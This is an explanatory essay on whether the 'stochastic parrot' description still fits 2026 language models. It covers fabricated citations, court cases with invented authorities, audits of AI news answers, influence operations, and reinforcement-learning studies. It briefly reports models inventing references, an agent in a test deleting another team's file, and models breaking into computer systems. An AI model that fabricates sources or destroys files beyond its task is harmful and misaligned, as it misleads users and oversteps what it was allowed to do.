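Language models still fabricated references in 2026. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 references from ten commercial models and found that improvement depended on the company. Accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when three or more models gave the same reference, presumably because separate models seldom fabricate the same one. The models gave no formal references in 3,030 answers to prompts that did not ask for them, so all the fabrication followed a request to cite.

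Fabrication has lasted longer than some optimists predicted. In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, predicted that it would be largely eliminated by 2025. Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (2024) reported a similar forecast from a former Google researcher. Sam Altman's 2023 prediction was more cautious. He expected a much better situation within about two years, and the figures for GPT-5 roughly match that.

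Bender said in August 2023 that fabrication "isn't fixable", because the technology did not suit its proposed uses. A prediction market based on that remark, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, at one point put the chance of a fix at 8%. She was right that fabrication would persist, but the share of answers with a major error fell by more than three-quarters between o3 and GPT-5.

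### Invented cases in court

Courts keep the best public record of fabrications that users failed to catch. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has since built a database of similar decisions. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged.

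The database held about 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, but professionals also miss fabricated material. The database lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used fabricated case law in a case that Georgia's Supreme Court decided in May 2026. The Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order. In April, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist.

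The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, but delays in finding cases may explain part of the fall. The four figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. The database held only 712 cases when 2025 ended, so Charlotin apparently kept finding older ones, and the latest counts will probably rise too.

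As AI use grows, however, a constant number of invented citations would mean a lower rate. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Hicks also warns of subtler mistakes, such as arguments that hurt the client, which lawyers can't catch just by checking that a case exists.

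Charlotin does not think there are that many cases, all things considered. The database misses uncaught fabrications, but its total is tiny compared with the millions of cases that courts handle. Bender and colleagues were right that readers, including experts, would miss fluent errors. The recorded harm in court has mostly been wasted time, fines and rejected filings.

Nobody routinely checks every reference in a scientific paper, so *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates how many are fabricated by looking for references that match no known publication. Some unmatched references existed before language models because of typing errors and gaps in the records, so the study counts only the increase since the models came into use. For example, if the share of unmatched references rose from 2% to 3%, it would attribute one percentage point to fabrication. The study found evidence in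 four large collections that invented references had entered the scientific record. Consultants have missed fabrications too. *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) describes a report about AI from the firm KPMG that was full of them.

### News answers and the people who read them

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest tests of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists judged 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45%. Significant problems with sourcing were the most common, appearing in 31% of answers, and 20% had significant problems with accuracy.

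Google's Gemini had significant sourcing errors in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other assistants. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a joke from one of the broadcaster's satirical programmes as fact, and linked to a British newspaper's video instead of the programme.

The frequency of problems also varied by question. Excluding sourcing, journalists found significant problems in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war and 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

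The 45% includes answers that the journalists marked down for missing context or for presenting opinion as fact, so it is not a rate of fabrication. The broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, and they did not grade human-written news for comparison. Among answers judged by the BBC, the share with significant problems fell from 51% in its previous study to 37%. But the chatbots declined to answer only 0.5% of all questions, down from 3% in that study, as Kalai and colleagues would expect of models rewarded for guessing.

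Many people trust such answers anyway. In separate BBC research, just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The audience for news from chatbots is also growing. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news.

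Bender and colleagues expected readers to assume that some person or group was accountable for the text. People who open ChatGPT know they are using a program, but many rely on the names it cites. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports that trust in AI answers depends on the news organisations they mention. In the BBC research, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors, so a broadcaster can lose trust because of text it didn't write.

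"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) also warned that synthetic text would circulate with no one accountable for it. Courts and tribunals have begun to hold responsible the people and companies that use such text. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for invented citations, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares.

### Text in bulk

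People who do not care whether text is true have used language models much as Bender and colleagues predicted. In June 2026 Techdirt published a complaint from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, about a site called News-USA Today. In two months the site had attributed quotes to five nonexistent experts from the group.

In the 2021 paper's more serious example, an extremist group could recruit people by filling message boards with synthetic posts, so that newcomers felt surrounded by like-minded people. State influence campaigns have tried something similar. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian campaigns, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

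The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators also used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The AI-written comments these operators posted on social media appeared to attract little attention.

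The comments most closely match the scenario in the 2021 paper, and they had the least effect. The campaigns had more effect when they seemed to come from a source readers could trust, such as a research centre or a named journalist. This fits the paper's point about accountability better than its point about volume. OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models, so its account is weak evidence of how common such campaigns are.

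Chatbots can also counter propaganda. In an August 2026 test by the US broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard, they mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse, according to *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026). However, *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but lent conspiracy theories some legitimacy through poor context and judgement.

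### Dangerous answers that are correct

Bender and colleagues briefly discussed people who ask a model for "dangerous knowledge", such as advice on avoiding tax. They thought, reasonably for GPT-3, that these users would know the answer was synthetic "and therefore not credible", and would treat it only as a clue to what was in the training data.

Misplaced trust does not explain the harm from models like those Kouremetis tested in 2026, which broke into computer systems without cheating in about a quarter of attempts. An attacker can run the code to see whether it works, and so doesn't need anyone to vouch for it. The harm comes from the model's skill, which the parrot description gave little reason to expect.

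Agents can also do damage without misleading a reader. In Gray Swan's test, an agent deleted another team's file by running a command. The 2021 paper's predictions do not cover this kind of harm.

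## Whether today's systems are still what was described

In 2020, Bender and Koller used "language model" to mean any system trained only to predict strings of text, whatever its design. An agent that deletes another team's file is very different from those systems. A defender of the parrot description can therefore argue that the description never covered the systems behind the successes of 2026. The strength of that argument depends on what developers have added since 2020 and how much ability the models had before those additions.

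### What developers have added

Bender and Koller accepted that a system with extra data could conceivably learn meaning "to the extent that the communicative intent is represented in that data". Today's leading systems get more than text to predict in at least four ways:

| Addition | What it supplies | Closest case in the 2020 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | Which answers people prefer | Conversations marked as successful or not |
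| Rewards for checkable answers | Whether an answer is correct or a program passes its tests | Unit tests in Java code, which count as partial grounding |
| Images | Pictures together with text about them | Photographs alongside words |
| Tools | The results of searches, programs and other actions | None, since the octopus learned only by listening |

Test results, ratings and tool results differ greatly in how much evidence they give about meaning. For Java, Bender and Koller defined meaning as the function that turns a program's inputs into its outputs, so every test result is a direct sample of that function. A rating is weak evidence of what anyone meant, because it shows only that someone preferred an answer. An error message from a tool depends on what a program did, and an agent can change the program and see whether the message goes away. A strict critic could still call tool results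 form, because they often reach the model as more text.

Gyges argues in *Polly Wants a Better Argument* that defenders of the parrot description face a dilemma. If their argument covers only systems trained on text prediction, it no longer applies to the leading ones, and using it against them is like proving that televisions are impossible because telegraphs cannot carry video. If it is meant to cover today's systems, its premises don't support it. Gyges adds that, by Bender and Koller's own criterion, models rewarded for passing tests do have access to meaning. That conclusion is reasonable for Java but hasty for English, because test results don't show why a speaker says something.

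The dilemma holds only if the additions matter a great deal. If today's systems owe most of their ability to text prediction, their successes are also evidence about the systems Bender and Koller described.

### How much ability the base model already has

Training with rewards, known as reinforcement learning, works by trial and error. The model attempts a problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. One common method then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

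advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct attempts get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, so training makes the correct ones more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore seems to need a model that already succeeds occasionally.

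Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether training with rewards gives models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba, on olympiad-level problems (Omni-MATH) and easier competition problems (MATH500).

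| Model | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps of reward training | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Reward training greatly improved the model's success rate on its first attempt, but it hardly changed, or slightly reduced, the number of problems the model could ever solve. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME contest. The reward-trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

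Solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts is a low bar. A model that gets a problem right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of doing so, but would be useless to someone who needs one answer and cannot check it. A model can also be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had used valid reasoning at least once on 24 of the 25 they checked from a set of school problems, and on five of the six AIME problems they could judge clearly.

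Yue and colleagues presented their finding as a limit of reward training, but it is also evidence that text prediction alone can teach a model a lot of mathematics. The base model solved a third of the MATH500 problems on its first attempt, and these are much harder than three plus five, which Bender and Koller thought beyond "any pure LM". The problems had been public since 2021, so the model may have seen some of the answers. The coding results are weaker evidence about text prediction, because Yue and colleagues started from models that already had some post-training.

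They also examined distillation, in which a small model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, and found that it increased the number of problems the small model could solve. Distillation is usually next-token training on new text, so here text prediction added abilities that training with rewards had not. But the stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had learned from rewards.

### Replies to Yue and colleagues

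Other researchers found that the result depends on the task. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) also reports that gains in mathematics mostly draw on what the base model can already do. But on zebra puzzles, where the solver deduces from clues who lives in which house, reward training let models solve problems that the base model could not. The paper attributes this difference to such puzzles probably being rarer in training text than mathematics or code.

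*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest counterexample. Sun and colleagues rewrote Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about factories that sort robots by their coloured tape, as puzzles in a new programming language, so no training text could have contained solutions. On one family of puzzles, the starting model failed in all 128 attempts, so all-or-nothing rewards taught it nothing, as the formula implies. Sun and colleagues then gave it partial credit for each test a program passed, before switching back to all-or-nothing rewards. For about 450 more steps, it succeeded less than 1% of the time. Then its success rate rose abruptly, and it eventually solved the whole family.

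The starting model had already gone through post-training, so this does not show what a base model lacks. In related experiments, the trained models did well on harder versions of familiar problems and on new combinations, but poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested agents that can search a set of documents. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each question, the agent solved 77 of 100 such questions before reward training and 81 after it. It solved five that it had previously failed and failed one that it had previously solved. This is weak evidence of a new ability, because six tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 22% of the time. The agents did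 not improve at mathematics, but Zhai and colleagues had not trained them on it.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (February 2026), a survey, concludes that rewards sharpen what a model can already do and may add new behaviour near the edge of its competence. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) is consistent with this. With 256 attempts at each problem, models given ordinary reward training scored slightly below their base models on average, while models trained on problems chosen to suit their current limits scored above them.

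All these studies used fairly small, openly available models. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train with rewards on a much larger scale and have not published comparisons like these for their leading systems. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis its base model could have done. But the defence that today's successes are no evidence of what text prediction can do is too strong, at least for school and competition mathematics.

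### "Just by chance"

Bender has sometimes applied the phrase to systems that are not trained only on text. In November 2024 she gave a lecture at Harvey Mudd College about ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and similar products. She wrote in her slides, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot* (Bender, 2024), that when the output is correct, "this is just by chance". According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she told the audience that they might as well ask a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that shows stock answers at random. She thought that letting a chatbot retrieve good documents first would not help, because its output would still be papier-mâché, even if made from good data.

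If "by chance" means that chatbots are right only as often as luck would allow, the claim is false. Unlike a Magic 8 Ball, which gives the same mix of answers to every question, a chatbot gives answers that depend on what it is asked. A random draw can also be very reliable. If training has led a model to give "Paris" a probability of 0.99 after a question about the capital of France, a random draw will give the right answer 99% of the time.

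Bender probably meant her description as a claim about how the program works, which high accuracy does not refute. In an October 2024 interview (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025, *Unsafe AI for Education*), she objected to the word "hallucination" because it suggests a system that is mostly right and sometimes slips. In her view, the program always produces a likely next word, whether or not the result is true. This account fits base models better than agents, which can run a calculation or open a document and change their answer because of what they find.

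She also says in her slides that a chatbot that is right 95% of the time is arguably more dangerous than one that is right half the time. She thinks even one that was always right would be a bad way to find information, because people would no longer refine their questions or learn how different sources relate to each other.

### A description or a hypothesis

In the same interview, Bender said that calling a language model a stochastic parrot is not an insult, because the phrase is "just a description". She meant that the program has no inner life. If the phrase is only a description, a defender can argue that no test result counts against it. In a May 2026 blog post, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender recalled that she had followed the phrase's use on social media since the paper came out.

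Her 2024 slides separate the language model from the product around it. The model only predicts likely words, the product's designers aim for text that human raters will score highly, and the chat window makes the result look like a conversation. But in the interview she applied the phrase to a product as well, calling Google's AI Overviews, which combine a language model with search, "a stochastic parrot thing". She also recalled that she and her co-authors had felt "on thin ice" with the parrot paper, because few people used language models to generate text in late 2020. She said people will believe that models that also learn from images contain more of a link between text and image than they do, but she did not say how much of a link they contain.

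Her co-author Margaret Mitchell (2026) wrote in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot* that the phrase was meant to expose a mistake in reasoning, in which people associate fluent language with intelligence and conclude that a fluent program must be intelligent. That reasoning is mistaken even if other evidence shows that some fluent programs are intelligent.

The claim that the phrase is only a description is hard to reconcile with the 2020 argument behind it, which had testable consequences. Bender and Koller thought memorised replies might earn high scores on tests that do not demand perfection, but their prediction about three plus five was wrong.

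Whether the description "without any reference to meaning" is false depends on how meaning is defined. If meaning requires an intention to communicate, a model's correct proof does not show that the model has one. If meaning requires only an internal state that tracks what the text is about, researchers can look for that state, as they did with the Othello model.

### What a description can tell a user

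Gyges argues that Bender and Koller's conclusion follows from their definition of meaning, so no observation could count against it. This is a practical problem for, say, a hospital deciding whether to let a program summarise patients' records. If GPT-2 and the best model of 2026 are both stochastic parrots, the hospital cannot learn from that description that one is much more accurate than the other. The hospital needs error rates and a comparison with the summaries its doctors write now.

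The description can also lead people to underestimate harm. Gyges points out that students using chatbots to write their essays is a problem only because the chatbots often do it well enough, and that China's government uses language models to monitor ethnic minorities. Someone who thinks these systems cannot work has little reason to oppose their use. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) similarly objects that the term was coined for base models and misinforms people about today's products. Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks* is sympathetic to the phrase but prefers "stochastic flocks" for systems made of several agents.

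The best reply is that a description can help people judge what a text is evidence of, even if it doesn't predict how often the system will be right. A program's fluent summary lacks the assurance a doctor gives by signing one, so a hospital should ask who has checked it and who will answer for mistakes. That advice applies however accurate the model is, and it would have helped the lawyers who cited invented cases in court filings.

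However, this reply supports checking and accountability, not a general refusal to use the systems. Bender's claim that synthetic text is worse than nothing in healthcare, education and the law is a claim about results. Supporting it would require comparing outcomes for patients, students and clients with and without the systems, and the comparison could show that she was wrong.

The table separates the main readings of the two phrases.

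| Reading | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Parrot: the model copies or rearranges stored text | Output stays close to the training text, and the model fails where that text has nothing similar | Correct results with no close source in the training text |
| Parrot: the model has no representation of what the text is about | Nothing inside the model tracks the situation and affects the output | Internal states that track it, and edits to them that change the output accordingly |
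| Parrot: text alone cannot teach meaning | A model trained only on text fails a sensitive enough test | Such a model passing every test that people devise, since a critic can always ask for a harder one |
| Parrot: the model has no intention to communicate | Nothing about how well it does tasks | A better account of intention that the model meets |
| Parrot: correct answers are luck | Accuracy close to guessing | Accuracy far above guessing on new questions |
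| Parrot: a warning to readers | People trust fluent text more than its accuracy justifies | Readers whose trust rises and falls with accuracy |
| Autocomplete: the model has the same kind of limits as a phone's word suggestions | Failure at planning, long tasks and unfamiliar problems, even in larger models | Dependable success at all three |
| Autocomplete: training on probable text leaves a bias | More errors when the right answer is an improbable piece of text | Equal accuracy on probable and improbable answers to equally hard questions |
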